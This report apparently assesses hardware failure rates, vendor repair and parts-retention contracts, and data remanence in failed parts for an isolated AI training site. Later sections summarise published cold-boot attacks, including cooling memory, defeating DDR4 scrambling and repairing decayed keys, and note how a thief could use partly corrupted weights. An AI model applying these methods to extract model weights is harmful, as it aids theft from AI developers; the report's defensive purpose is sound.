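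Row remapping replaces a faulty row of memory with a spare one. The GPU must be reset to complete the remapping, but until then it can stop using the faulty page and carry on. Containment ends only the programs using the faulty address, so the error cannot spread to others. Cui and colleagues estimate that remapping or containment dealt with 92% of the uncorrectable memory errors on the H100s. A synchronous training run would still stop when one of its processes ended, but the GPU could stay in the server.

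An H100 averaged 88,768 hours between uncorrectable memory errors and an A100 averaged 283,271 hours, which is the 3.2-fold difference that Kim and colleagues cite. Most of the gap reflects the H100's larger memory, since its average time between errors per gigabyte was only 24% shorter than the A100's. Cui and colleagues also suggest that the H100's memory runs at a lower voltage, which makes errors more likely, and that it is harder to cool because it has more stacks.

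The comparison depends on 34 errors in one group and 24 in the other. If the errors were independent, the true ratio per GPU could plausibly be anywhere from 1.9 to 5.4, and the difference per gigabyte could be due to chance. The H100s were also new, while the A100 data cover two and a half years, so early failures may have made the H100 look worse.

Cui and colleagues attribute the eight failed remappings to a shortage of spare rows, since each GPU can remap at most 512 rows. But all 608 H100s logged only 16 successful remappings after uncorrectable errors, far too few to exhaust even one GPU's supply. One region of the memory may run out of spare rows before the others. Remappings after corrected errors could also have used up the spare rows unnoticed, since a B200 in Lablup's cluster remapped 254 rows without raising an error code.

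### Six replaced GPUs

During the study, Delta's staff replaced four A100s that would no longer start and two H100s that had uncorrectable memory errors and failed remappings. The study counted 14,821 error events on the A100s and 1,821 on the H100s, so overall fewer than one event in 2,000 led to a replacement.

The replacements amount to 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. With so few replacements, the true rates could be between 0.1% and 0.9% for the A100 and between 0.1% and 3% for the H100.

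These rates are probably too low for a large training site. Delta's A100s were busy only 51% of the time and its H100s only 41%, and about three quarters of the jobs used a single GPU. The count also starts after the system went into regular service. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the study, describes an earlier period of extensive testing, hardware replacements and software fixes. The system had a critical error every 0.15 hours during that period, compared with every 1.4 hours afterwards. The paper does not report how many parts the staff replaced during the testing period. An isolated site would have to handle these early replacements too, unless it finished testing before it closed its boundary.

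A reset can take a server out of service for hours even when no part is replaced. After one double-bit memory error, a server was unavailable for 19 hours while staff cleared it of jobs and reset the GPU. A system processor error took 23 hours to resolve, but a reboot after a contained memory error took only two minutes. On average, Delta's GPU servers were unavailable for 9 to 10 minutes a day. Cui and colleagues estimate that a large job would need 5% more servers than it uses to reach 99.9% availability. An isolated site can keep those extra servers inside its boundary and have its own staff do the resets.

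### Servers that staff avoid

Kokolis and colleagues call servers that fail repeatedly "lemon nodes" and searched for them using 28 days of data on error codes, repair tickets, removals from service and failed jobs. They found 24 on RSC-1 (1.2% of its servers) and 16 on RSC-2 (1.7%). The lemon nodes on RSC-1 affected 13% of its daily jobs. After Meta began detecting and removing lemon nodes, the failure rate of jobs using 512 or more GPUs fell from 14% to 4%.

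The published breakdown of causes is consistent with 39 servers. Eleven had a GPU fault, eight a host memory fault and six a PCIe fault. Three had faulty network cards, two had faulty power supplies and one had a faulty processor. Host memory is much more prominent here than in the table of failed jobs, perhaps because ordinary health checks had already caught the more obvious GPU faults. Three of the lemon nodes had a problem with the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server, which might be fixable without a new part.

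More than 85% of the servers that Meta identified this way failed a later test. Individual users judged servers less reliably. Many researchers at Meta excluded servers from their own jobs, but these exclusions did not correlate strongly with node failures.

Lablup examined such exclusions on its cluster of 504 B200 GPUs. It had 55 days of metrics and 73 days of logs, which covered 224 multi-server training sessions. Operators excluded a server if its hardware had failed, if it seemed slow or as a precaution. At least two of the three servers they excluded most often had slowed training. The operators judged speed by comparing whole sessions, which could also have differed in other ways.

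Slow training also doesn't prove a hardware fault. Lablup cites work by Lin and colleagues in which slow workers affected 42.5% of training jobs, mainly because the software had divided the work unevenly or had paused to free memory. An isolated site should test slow servers itself before it sends any to a vendor, just as it should if it removes machines in groups, as ByteDance does.

### Rates from IBM, vivo and Google

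*ReviveMoE* describes IBM's figure of 2–5% a month as the share of servers with a hardware failure. This equals 0.7 to 1.6 failures per 1,000 servers a day, somewhat below the rates at which Meta's large jobs stop. A lower rate is expected, since software also stops jobs and one bad server can stop several jobs. The citation does not give the share of failures that ended in a replaced part.

vivo, the Chinese phone maker, trained its BlueLM model on a cluster with thousands of GPUs. According to the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report*, the daily hardware failure rate was initially 2%, and vivo reduced it to 0.1% by working on recurring problems such as memory errors and invalid calculation results. The report doesn't define the rate. If it means the share of servers that fail each day, 0.1% is about 3% a month, in the middle of IBM's range. The initial 2% would be about 60% a month, which shows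 how much busier a repair team could be in a cluster's early life. Because repaired machines at vivo tended to fail again, some repairs at an isolated site will probably use two or more spares, and a count of broken servers is too low as an estimate of parts.

Google publishes availability figures for its TPUs but no replacement rate. *Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs* (Vasudev and Pichika, 2026) describes a system of 9,216 chips in 144 groups of 64, which Google calls cubes. If one chip or link in a cube fails, the whole cube counts as unhealthy, though customers can still use its other chips. At least 130 cubes are fully healthy for 95% of a month, and at least 125 for 99%.

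Google's model assumes that each cube is healthy with the same probability, independently of the others. The figure of 130 cubes then implies that 6–7% of cubes are unhealthy on average. If chips also fail independently, each chip or its links must be out of service about 0.1% of the time. A chip would then have one outage every 2.7 years if outages last a day, or every 19 years if they last a week. Some of these outages presumably end with a reset or a repaired link, so the availability figures don't give a replacement rate.

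None of these averages covers a defect in a whole batch of parts. Titan, a supercomputer with older NVIDIA GPUs, had to have them replaced en masse. An isolated site in that position would have to let in thousands of parts in a short time or run with a shrinking cluster.

### How often drives and memory modules fail

One operator, commenting on Hacker News as bluedino, estimates that a memory module or a drive fails once for every 50 to 100 GPU failures. The estimate appears in *Keeping 20k GPUs healthy* (jxmorris12, 2026), a discussion of a report from Modal, which runs more than 20,000 GPUs rented from large cloud providers.

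*Keeping 20,000 GPUs healthy* (Belotti and Chang, 2025) contains no such ratio. It says only that nobody at Modal can remember a degraded processor core. Modal would also have difficulty counting broken parts, because it leaves any physical repair to the cloud provider. When a GPU malfunctions, Modal stops using the entire server and either reinstalls its software or gives the server up.

One of the Modal report's authors replied in the discussion that the ratio looked roughly right. The author put the annual rate at about 1% for drive failures and 1–4% for uncorrectable errors in host memory, and the average time between critical errors at 50 days for H100s and 65 days for A100s. But a critical error here is one that requires a GPU reset. The author added that only a minority of GPU failures seem to be permanent, so the ratio compares broken drives with GPUs that mostly still work.

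Meta's counts give several different ratios:

- On RSC-1 and RSC-2, there were 27 or 28 GPU failures for each host memory failure. Without the system processor timeouts, which were a software problem on RSC-1, the ratios are 13 and 24. There is no row for drives.
- The Llama 3 log has 268 interruptions from GPUs and five from drives and host memory, or 54 to one.
- Meta's 32,000-GPU job had 205 interruptions from GPU compute and HBM and 30 from drives, or about seven to one, at a time when a firmware bug was disabling drives.
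- Among the lemon nodes, 11 had a GPU fault and eight a host memory fault.

Only the Llama 3 log falls in the range of 50 to 100.

The ratio changes again if one counts replaced parts. A DGX H100 has ten drives, so at a 1% annual replacement rate, a site would replace one drive a year for every ten servers. At Delta's replacement rates, the same ten servers would need only 0.3 to 0.7 new GPUs a year. If every GPU and HBM interruption in the Llama 3 log had led to a new GPU, about 9% of GPUs would need replacing each year, or seven for every ten servers. A site could therefore replace between 0.3 and 7 GPUs for every drive. An isolated site should not treat failed drives as rare exceptions, especially since drives keep data without power.

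The reply leaves unclear whether the 1–4% for memory modules is a rate per module or per server. Meta's data suggest it is per server, because host memory faults caused a failed job on about 2% of servers a year in both clusters. If each fault led to one replaced module and each server has 32 modules, as a DGX H100 does, about 0.06% of modules are replaced each year.

### Replacement rates by part

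The table gives annual rates per part. "Measured" rates come from counts of replaced parts, and "inferred" rates come from failures or an operator's estimate.

| Part | Replaced per year | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 GPU | 0.4% | Measured | Four of 448 in 895 days, Cui and colleagues |
| H100 GPU in a GH200 module | 0.8% | Measured | Two of 608 in 146 days, Cui and colleagues |
| B200 GPU | At least 1.3% | Measured | One known case among 504 in 55 days, Lablup |
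| H100 GPU in a large training run | 3–9% | Inferred | Meta's 32,000-GPU job and Llama 3 log, if every GPU compute and HBM interruption led to a replacement |
| A100 GPU at Meta | Missing | Only a ratio measured | Three times as many swaps on RSC-1 as on RSC-2, Kokolis and colleagues |
| TPU | Missing | Missing | Only availability published, Vasudev and Pichika |
| Drive | About 1% | Inferred | Estimate by a Modal engineer in the discussion opened by jxmorris12 |
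| Host memory module | About 0.06% | Inferred | Failed jobs in Kokolis and colleagues, with 32 modules per server |
| Power supply | Missing | Missing | Servers keep running on the remaining supplies, so job failures reveal little |
| Network card, cable or transceiver | Missing | Missing | Link failures recorded, but not how many needed a new part |
| Processor | Missing | Missing | One case among 39 lemon nodes, Kokolis and colleagues |
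| Switch, fan or liquid-cooling part | Missing | Missing | No counts of replaced parts |

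## What vendors' service documents require: diagnosis, returns and engineers on site

Vendors' repair records could fill many of the gaps in this table, but vendors keep them private. Their service terms are easier to find, and state what an operator must send out and whom it must let in when a part fails. These terms are written for ordinary customers, and a company that buys 100,000 accelerators would probably negotiate its own contract and keep it confidential. The published documents are therefore good evidence of what vendors demand by default and which exceptions they already sell, but weak evidence of how the largest customers handle repairs.

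### From an error code to a returned GPU

The process is simplest for a DGX server, because NVIDIA makes both the server and its GPUs. NVIDIA's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023) sets out each side's duties. NVIDIA's *GPU Debug Guidelines* (2026) and an older guide for GPU cards, *RMA Process* (2023), describe the tests. The table combines the three documents.

| Step | Who does it | What crosses the site boundary |
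|---|---|---|
| Notice the error and take the server out of service | Operator | Nothing |
| Run a health check | Operator | Nothing, once the tool is inside |
| Run NVIDIA's field diagnostic | Operator, on the vendor's instructions | Diagnostic software comes in |
| Open a support case and submit logs | Operator | Logs go out |
| Confirm the fault and approve the return | NVIDIA engineer, with the operator's help | More data may go out |
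| Ship the replacement | NVIDIA | A part comes in |
| Swap the part | Operator or visiting technician, depending on the part | A technician may come in |
| Test the repaired server | Operator or technician | Nothing |
| Send back the failed part | Operator | A part goes out |
| Analyse the failure | NVIDIA | Nothing more |

The operator usually starts from an XID code. If a GPU drops off the PCIe bus, NVIDIA's guide tells the operator to clear the server of jobs and report the fault. The guide also labels XID 31 as a suspected hardware problem and refers the operator to the hardware vendor, but on the Delta system, restarting the program was usually enough. At Delta's rate, 100,000 GPUs would log about 2,000 XID 31 errors a day. A site that runs one well-tested program should see far fewer, but it would still need its own rule for which ones to report.

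For the health check, NVIDIA provides DCGM, whose long test takes about 30 minutes. The field diagnostic is more thorough, testing the GPU's arithmetic units, its data transfers and all the memory that programs can use. NVIDIA usually requires it before an RMA. It runs only on GPUs with memory error correction on, and NVIDIA rejects claims for faults that appear only with the correction off.

NVIDIA starts an RMA only after one of its engineers has confirmed that the support contract covers the machine and that the part needs replacing. Under the DGX terms, NVIDIA then ships the replacement by the next business day and may do so before receiving the old part. NVIDIA decides whether to replace one part or the whole server, and it may send refurbished parts. Other people have already handled a refurbished part, which makes tampering harder to rule out, so an isolated site would want its contract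 to specify new ones. NVIDIA also needs the correct installation address to meet its shipping times, so each spare has a known destination, which would help an attacker who wanted to alter it on the way.

The next-day shipping promise starts when an NVIDIA engineer approves the replacement, so the wait after a failure is longer. NVIDIA ranks each case by how badly it affects the customer's business. A cluster with standby servers can work around one broken server, so most single failures would count as "moderate" by NVIDIA's definitions. For these, NVIDIA promises a first response within one business day under standard support, or within four business hours under the more expensive business-critical support. On standard terms, a replacement could take two business days to leave NVIDIA's warehouse after the operator opens the case, even if the engineer approves it in the first reply.

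The operator has ten days from delivery to hand the old part to the carrier in NVIDIA's packaging. NVIDIA then tries to reproduce the failure and find its cause. If a site keeps its failed parts, NVIDIA can't do this analysis, and a defect affecting a whole production run may take longer to find.

Many large clusters use NVIDIA GPUs in servers made by other companies, such as Dell or HPE. Under NVIDIA's *Enterprise Solution Support* (2025), NVIDIA helps diagnose a GPU in such a server, but the customer has to arrange the replacement through the server's maker. Both companies may therefore see the logs of the same fault.

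### What the logs contain and where they go

For a clear hardware fault, NVIDIA's older checklist requires two log files. One comes from a script installed with NVIDIA's driver, which collects a list of the PCIe devices, the operating system's messages and the status of the GPUs. The other is the field diagnostic's log. NVIDIA's 2026 guidelines add the DCGM logs and, for servers with NVLink switches, the logs of the software that manages those switches. These files mainly describe the hardware, but the operating system's messages can also include the names of servers, users and programs, so someone would have to read them before release.

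When the field diagnostic passes or cannot run, the operator must also give NVIDIA the name of the application that was running, a description of the failure and its frequency, and step-by-step instructions for reproducing it. Under the 2026 guidelines, NVIDIA also asks for the software framework, its version and, if possible, links to the source code. An AI developer's training code may be nearly as secret as its model weights.

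These cases may be common. If the field diagnostic misses the same share of faults as NVIDIA's tool did at ByteDance, almost a third of faulty machines would need this more revealing evidence.

The most sensitive data comes from debugging a crashed program, because a debugger can read the program's memory, including the model's weights. NVIDIA recommends attaching its debugger, CUDA-GDB, to the application and gathering as much data as possible up to the crash. NVIDIA can use this data to look for faults in its system software. None of the RMA checklists requires a memory dump for a broken GPU, so an operator could refuse to release dumps and still claim most replacements.

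The script, DCGM and the field diagnostic run on the server and leave log files there, so they don't seem to need a connection to NVIDIA. But NVIDIA expects a connection when it provides support. The DGX terms require customers to give whatever access NVIDIA may reasonably require, including access over the internet or a virtual private network, visits to the site, and test cases that NVIDIA can reproduce. The 2025 terms for other makers' servers allow remote access only if both sides agree. Some extra services, such as help from NVIDIA's site reliability engineers, are available only remotely.

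An isolated operator could carry reviewed logs to an outside office and submit them through NVIDIA's portal. This would be slower and would need a written exception to the clause on access. A site with 12,500 servers would also need more than the four users that the standard terms allow a DGX customer to name for technical support.

NVIDIA's contract offers little compensation if customer data leaks. It excludes damages for lost data and caps NVIDIA's total liability at the price of the product, which is far less than the cost of training a frontier model. The customer is responsible for removing its data before a repair or return. NVIDIA and its service providers also exchange customer information to deliver the service.

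### What a customer may replace

NVIDIA lists the parts of a DGX H100 that customers may replace themselves:

- data drives, boot drives and the riser card that holds the boot drives
- the network card for storage and a 50-gigabit Ethernet card
- memory modules
- power supplies, power cords and fan modules
- the trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that can hold encryption keys
- the battery, the front console board, the bezel and the rack-mounting kit

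The operator's own staff can therefore swap the parts most obviously likely to hold data, without an outsider touching them. But the staff have to use replacements from NVIDIA, so they can't buy an identical drive on the open market.

The list omits the processors, the motherboard, the GPUs and the tray that holds the GPUs. GPUs were the most frequent source of trouble in the Llama 3 run. The list also omits most of the network cards, because it includes none of the cards for the network that links GPUs in different servers.

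NVIDIA's engineers probably replace the GPU trays. NVIDIA's March 2026 datasheet includes an on-site engineer for field-replaceable units in standard support, but it doesn't name the tray. NVIDIA's web page lists these engineers under both standard support and paid additions, so an operator would have to check its contract. Under the 2023 terms, NVIDIA sends technicians at its discretion and only where it has them available.

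An isolated site could train its own staff to do this work if NVIDIA authorized them, which is a realistic request for a customer of this size. Under the standard terms, support becomes void if a customer removes the server's case during self-service, and it doesn't cover damage from repairs by anyone except NVIDIA or its authorized representatives. The rule about the case fits poorly with NVIDIA's own list, which includes memory modules and the TPM, because those parts are inside the server. NVIDIA already authorizes outside companies to service its products and invites customers to ask for instructions that the manual lacks, so authorizing a site's own technicians would be a modest extension.

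NVIDIA gives the same list for the next-generation DGX B200. The contents page of NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Service Manual* lists procedures for drives, memory, fans and several control boards, but none for the GPU tray.

### Liquid-cooled racks

The change is larger in liquid-cooled racks. According to NVIDIA, a DGX GB200 rack has 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two processors, and nine trays of NVLink switches. A site with 100,000 accelerators would have 25,000 compute trays in about 1,400 racks. NVIDIA allows customers to replace only power supplies, the modules that manage them, and cache drives. They may no longer replace boot drives, memory or network cards.

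A drive swap also takes more equipment out of service. NVIDIA (2025) tells technicians to switch off the whole compute tray, change the drive, restart the tray and rebuild the storage array, which leaves four GPUs idle during the work. If the drives use encryption, staff have to switch it off before the rebuild and back on afterwards, a step that is easy to forget. By default, technicians then return the failed drive, which is the part most likely to hold data. The manual requires them to return a failed power supply, which holds almost no data, only if NVIDIA requests it.

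The published manual has no procedure for a failed GPU in these racks. The unit that leaves the site may well be a whole tray or a board with several chips. The retention terms of the server maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) name "superchips" (modules that combine GPUs with a processor) and whole GPU trays among the defective units that customers must return. If a complete tray goes back because of one bad GPU, three healthy GPUs and two processors go with it, along with any drives still installed. Staff could remove the four cache drives first, but they would need NVIDIA's consent to remove the boot drive, which isn't on the list.

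NVIDIA's newer rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, still has four GPUs in each tray. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists five drive bays and up to 1,152 GB of high-bandwidth memory per tray, compared with 640 GB in an entire DGX H100. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) describe the tray as cableless, and the blogger manishklach adds that it has no fans or hoses. With fewer cables to reconnect, technicians should be able to change a tray faster and with fewer mistakes. This would make it more tempting to swap whole trays instead of looking for the faulty part inside.

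Liquid cooling complicates the return too. For its SN6000 switches, NVIDIA warns that a unit full of coolant can deform when the temperature changes in transit. Technicians have two options:

- They can drain part of the coolant, after asking NVIDIA how much. The switch can then travel at temperatures from −40 to 70 °C.
- They can connect a hose between its two coolant ports to give the liquid room to expand. The range is then 5 to 60 °C.

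With either method, the switch should reach NVIDIA's laboratory within 45 days. An operator that wanted to hold returned equipment for longer to inspect it would have to drain and store the unit in some other way that NVIDIA accepts.

### Bringing diagnostics and firmware in

For work on a DGX H100, NVIDIA recommends a laptop, a USB key with tools and drivers, and another with the operating system. A visiting engineer would normally bring these. At an isolated site, they would be a direct way to introduce malicious software or carry data out. The operator could avoid this by keeping its own laptop and USB keys on site, loading them with files that its staff have checked, and making visitors use them.

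An isolated site needs a separate, regular route for importing firmware. Even the replacement procedure for a GB200 power supply includes a firmware update if the new unit requires one. The release notes for the newer DGX GB300 list a digitally signed firmware file and the versions of the GPU driver, operating system and other software that NVIDIA tested as a set. The signature lets the site check that the file came from NVIDIA and that nobody has changed it since, but it does not protect against a flaw that NVIDIA overlooked or an attacker who has obtained NVIDIA's signing key. Because NVIDIA tests these versions together, one new component may require the site to import several files at once.

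An operator that refuses all updates could lose vendor support. Dell's *Keep Your GPU* (2024), a contract for retaining failed GPUs, requires customers to keep software and firmware at or above minimum versions that Dell sets. Dell can deny support for a server running older versions. The site therefore needs a repeatable process for checking and importing update files.

### Contracts for keeping failed parts

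Vendors sell media retention services to customers who can't let failed parts leave the site. NVIDIA's *Media Retention Services* (2020), a datasheet for the DGX A100, lists two versions. The cheaper one covers only solid-state drives, and the comprehensive one covers "all components within the covered system". NVIDIA's *Media Retention Services* (2023) extends both to the DGX H100, and NVIDIA's *Value Add Support Services* now offers the comprehensive version for network switches as well. Despite its name, the comprehensive version excludes drives. Scan's *NVIDIA PNY DGX A100 3-Year Comprehensive Media Retention Service*, a reseller's listing, tells customers who also want to keep their drives to buy both.

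"All components" should include GPUs and their boards, but NVIDIA limits the service to "eligible" components and publishes no list of them. The price suggests that GPUs and their boards are eligible. CompSource's *DGX H200 8X 141GB EXT* lists comprehensive retention for one eight-GPU server at about $103,000, while Aztek Computers' *718-DG7074+P2INR31* lists drive retention for the same model at about $4,900. A contract that covered only memory modules and minor boards would be unlikely to cost as much as $103,000. The two prices may be for different periods. The code for the comprehensive contract ends in "I60", and NVIDIA's *Media Retention Service Programs Datasheet* (2018) used "I12" and "I36" for one and three years, so the $103,000 probably covers five years.

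The 2018 datasheet also contains a clear precedent. NVIDIA sold a separate service that let customers with security concerns keep the old GPU sled when they upgraded a DGX-1, an early NVIDIA server, to newer GPUs.

Server makers are stricter about GPUs. The table compares the offers, including two from Dell's *Keep Your Hard Drive for Enterprise/Keep Your Components for Enterprise* (2023).

| Service | Parts the customer may keep | GPUs and GPU boards |
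|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA drive retention | Solid-state drives | No |
| NVIDIA comprehensive retention | All eligible components except solid-state drives | Probably, but NVIDIA publishes no list |
| HPE comprehensive retention | Memory, network and other cards, controllers, network devices, processors, system boards | No, the customer must return them |
| Dell Keep Your Hard Drive | Drives | No |
| Dell Keep Your Components | Drives, memory, motherboards, power supplies and more | No, for Dell's PowerEdge servers |
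| Dell Keep Your GPU | GPUs, with the limits below | GPUs yes; boards not mentioned |

HPE's newer wording explicitly excludes GPUs. The exclusion is easy to miss because HPE promised in an older brief that customers could keep "all data retentive components", and that brief didn't list GPUs.

Dell's GPU contract allows too few repairs and too few retained GPUs for a large training site. It covers one repair per server in each contract term. The customer may keep defective GPUs only up to 5% of those under contract, or 5,000 at a site with 100,000, and must return any others to Dell. If the site replaced 3–9% of its GPUs a year, the range inferred from Meta's logs, it would reach the 5% limit in 7 to 20 months. At the 0.8% a year measured on Delta's H100s, it would take about six years. Servers that fail repeatedly would exceed the one-repair limit sooner.

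The contract also excludes any replacement programme that Dell starts itself. If Dell decided to replace a faulty batch, as happened with the GPUs of the Titan supercomputer, customers would have no right to keep the old ones, although this would probably be the largest outflow of GPUs a site ever faced. If an operator accidentally sends back a GPU it was entitled to keep, the GPU becomes Dell's property, and Dell has no duty to return it or erase any data on it. A private AI company might not qualify for GPU retention, since a datasheet from Dell (2024) describes it as a paid option for federal customers.

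An operator can also keep failed parts without a retention contract. Under the DGX terms, if a customer doesn't return a failed part within ten days, NVIDIA or a reseller invoices them for the replacement at the current list price. A retention contract is in effect insurance against these invoices. The terms also excuse NVIDIA from its obligations to the extent that unreturned parts prevent it from meeting them, so an operator that plans to keep every failed part would be wise to get a written waiver, which the terms allow.

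None of these contracts covers destroying the data. Dell explicitly excludes erasure and destruction, and HPE leaves destruction to the customer. HPE customers must also say before the swap that they want to keep the part, and must copy the details from its label, so a site that keeps every part still sends out a list of what it has kept.

### Spares and engineers on site

Keeping spares on site shortens the wait for a replacement, and parts arrive before the failures they will fix. Staff can inspect a part weeks before they need it and choose at random which spare goes into which server, so an attacker who has altered one part can't predict where it will end up. The customer manages the stock. NVIDIA's spares list for the DGX A100 includes drives, memory modules, network cards, fans and power supplies, but no GPUs or GPU boards. NVIDIA's current overview likewise describes the spares service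 as one for customer-replaceable units. To hold spare GPUs, the operator would have to buy complete extra servers or negotiate a special stock.

The usual alternative is a visit from an engineer. With NVIDIA's fastest option, an engineer arrives within four hours of the completed diagnostic test, in regions where NVIDIA has the staff. NVIDIA also offers a next-business-day service for network equipment, but the engineer takes two business days to arrive if the operator hasn't finished the tests and identified the faulty part by 3 p.m. NVIDIA may need up to eight weeks to set up on-site service at a new location.

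These services work because the vendor can send whichever engineer is free. An isolated site that has to vet visitors beforehand would need a short list of named engineers, who might be busy elsewhere when something breaks. Some of them might not work for the vendor, since NVIDIA delivers some services through agents and Dell may assign its service to outside providers. The published options don't include an engineer stationed permanently at the site, though a customer of this size could presumably pay for one.

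Outsiders may also need to come in for installation and audits. Anyone who buys a DGX system with more than four GPUs must also buy installation from NVIDIA or an authorized company, though this can take place before the operator closes the boundary. The 2025 terms for other makers' servers require a yearly inventory of the supported equipment, and NVIDIA reserves the right to check it with an on-site audit. An audit could come at any time, so the contract would have to restrict it.

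### Evidence of scale

NVIDIA, Dell and HPE don't give a number of technicians per server or an average repair time in these documents. They commit to response and delivery times, but an engineer who arrives within four hours can still take days to find the fault. The only published working times are for tests. The long DCGM test takes about 30 minutes and the stress test NVIDIA recommends after servicing takes about 20, which adds up to about 50 minutes of machine time per repair, not counting the field diagnostic and the swap. One technician can run these tests on many servers at once, so this figure can't be used to work out how many staff are needed.

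NVIDIA's warranty liability gives a rough idea of what it expects repairs to cost. OpenCapital's *Standard and Extended Product Warranty Accrual*, compiled from company filings, puts the liability at $2.95 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2026, up from $2.08 billion a year earlier. OpenCapital's *Current portion of accrued product warranty* gives the same $2.95 billion, and $2.81 billion for the end of the financial year in January. It is unclear whether $2.95 billion is the whole liability, as the first page labels it, or only the part due within a year, as the second does.

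Even an exact warranty liability would be weak evidence of how often GPUs fail, because it is an estimate of future costs for everything a company has sold. It can rise because sales have grown, each replacement has become more expensive, or one product has a known defect. Estimating a replacement rate from it would require the number of units under warranty and the average cost of a claim, both for data-center GPUs alone.

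## Tests of what failed parts still hold, and how they are erased or destroyed

Vendors' terms determine which failed parts an operator has to return, and the operator needs to know what data those parts still hold. Drives and the flash chips on circuit boards keep their contents for years without power, although the chips store far less. Memory loses its contents within seconds or minutes unless someone keeps it cold.

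### What each part keeps without power

| Part | Keeps data without power | What it may hold |
|---|---|---|
| Data drive | Yes | Checkpoints, training data, logs |
| Boot drive | Yes | Operating system, logs, passwords, memory dumps from crashes |
| Flash chips on motherboards, GPU boards and network cards | Yes | Firmware, settings, error records, sometimes passwords or keys |
| Trusted platform module (TPM) | Yes | Encryption keys |
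| Optical transceiver | Yes, a very small amount | Maker, model, serial number |
| Power supply | Yes, a very small amount | Firmware, fault records |
| Host memory | For seconds or minutes | Training data, saved training state, disk encryption keys |
| HBM | Probably for seconds or minutes | Weights, activations, gradients |

Such parts generally work this way, but individual models differ. For example, some network cards contain a small computer with its own storage, and switches often have a boot drive. A manufacturer can clarify what a particular model contains with a statement of volatility, which describes the memories in a product. The July 2025 draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) suggests using these statements to choose equipment, but warns that vendors may describe volatility differently. An operator about to order 12,500 servers is in a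 good position to demand a statement for every board.

The amount of data matters as much as the type. A 4 TB model with two trillion weights would fit on two of a DGX H100's cache drives, which hold about 3.8 TB each, or on one larger drive from a storage server. If the DGX H100 spreads each file across all eight of its cache drives, a single drive holds only an eighth of each file.

A GPU with 80 GB of HBM can hold at most 2% of this model, and in practice less, because activations and gradients also take up space. A 64 GB module of host memory can hold at most 1.6%. A newer Vera Rubin tray, with 1,152 GB of HBM, could hold 29%. Compressing the weights from two bytes each to half a byte would shrink the model to 1 TB, and one 80 GB GPU could then hold 8% of it.

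Board flash is too small to be useful for stealing weights. An attacker would need 62,500 chips of 64 MB each to carry out 4 TB. But a 256-bit encryption key takes up only 32 bytes, so one chip could hold the keys to thousands of encrypted drives. Even an optical transceiver often has a small area where the host can write a few keys.

### How quickly memory loses its contents

Host memory and HBM are both dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as a charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the hardware refreshes every cell many times a second. The interval between refreshes is short enough that almost no cell loses its value, and most cells would keep their charge for much longer than one interval.

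In *Lest We Remember*, Halderman, Schoen and colleagues (2008) measured how long the memory in six computers, made between 1999 and 2007, kept its data without being refreshed. They filled part of the memory with a pseudorandom pattern, stopped refreshing it, and later counted the wrong bits. An error rate of 50% means no data is left, because random guessing would do as well. At normal operating temperatures (25 to 44 °C), the memory that lost its data fastest reached 50% in about 2.5 seconds, and the slowest took an average of 35 seconds.

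Cooling made the data last much longer. The researchers cooled the chips to about −50 °C by spraying them with an upside-down can of compressed-air duster. In all four machines they cooled, at least 99.9% of the bits would have been correct after a minute without power. They also removed one module from its computer and kept it in liquid nitrogen for an hour, after which only 0.17% of its bits were wrong.

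A few wrong bits would not necessarily stop a thief. Computers often store values derived from an encryption key next to the key, and Halderman and colleagues used this redundancy to repair damaged keys. With 10% of the bits decayed, they could reconstruct nearly any 128-bit key for AES, a standard cipher, in a few seconds. Model weights lack this redundancy, but a thief may be able to use them without repairing every error. If one bit in a thousand is wrong, about 1.6% of 16-bit weights contain an error. The most harmful errors would make a weight extremely large, so a thief could find those weights and set them to zero.

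Later processors scramble data before writing it to memory. They combine it with pseudorandom numbers using XOR, an operation that restores the original data when applied a second time. Yitbarek, Aga and colleagues, in *Cold Boot Attacks are Still Hot* (2017), showed how to get around this on Intel processors with DDR4 memory:

- They filled a module with zeros on a machine with scrambling switched off.
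- They cooled the module and moved it to a machine with scrambling switched on.
- That machine tried to unscramble the zeros as it read them. XOR with zero leaves a number unchanged, so the output was the scrambling numbers themselves.

Each memory channel used 4,096 of these numbers, up from 16 in the previous generation, but this was still too few to protect the contents. The researchers cooled a module to −25 °C, moved it to another computer and recovered a disk encryption key.

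Newer memory is less of a problem at room temperature. The firmware company 3mdeb tested DDR4 and DDR5 modules. Its *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025) reports that most are unlikely to hold useful data after 10 seconds without power. For one module, 3mdeb recommends waiting two minutes. An orderly shutdown and a sudden power cut gave practically the same results. These times are approximate because testers entered the temperature and the time without power by hand, according to 3mdeb's *Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2* (2025).

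The tests also leave out error-correcting memory, which servers normally use. Firmware overwrites this memory at startup, so 3mdeb could not measure what had survived. The overwriting does not protect a removed module, because an attacker can put it in a computer that skips this step, as Halderman and colleagues point out.

None of these studies tested HBM. It probably loses data at least as quickly as other DRAM does at room temperature, because it runs hot and heat speeds up the leakage. It is also harder to steal. Nobody can pull a memory stack off a GPU in a few seconds, so an attacker would probably have to restart the GPU with software that reads the memory before anything clears it. Yitbarek and colleagues similarly note that soldering memory chips to a motherboard makes an attack more cumbersome but not impossible. An operator could reduce the uncertainty by running a power-off test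 on its own GPUs.

In an ordinary repair, the data in memory has usually decayed before the part leaves the hall. A thief who comes prepared could preserve the data, for instance with a cooling spray or a small power supply that keeps the module powered outside its slot. A waiting period doesn't help if the thief can take the module away at once, so someone has to watch the removal.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) sets a waiting period with a wide margin. Its *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026), also known as Policy Manual 9-12, accepts DRAM as sanitized after an hour without any power, including from backup batteries. The same rule applies to static RAM, which is used for caches in processors and GPUs. The manual recommends unplugging the equipment and then holding down the power button to drain its capacitors. Shutting down a server without unplugging it does not start the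 hour for all its memory, because the baseboard management controller keeps running on standby power.

Memory that has held the same value for a long time may also change physically, an effect called burn-in. Halderman and colleagues cite Gutmann, who recommended moving encryption keys to a new memory location every few minutes for this reason. Training changes the weights at every step, so burn-in is probably a greater concern on servers that run a finished model and may keep the same weights in the same cells for weeks. The NSA's one-hour rule has no exception for burn-in.

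### Why a successful erase command proves little

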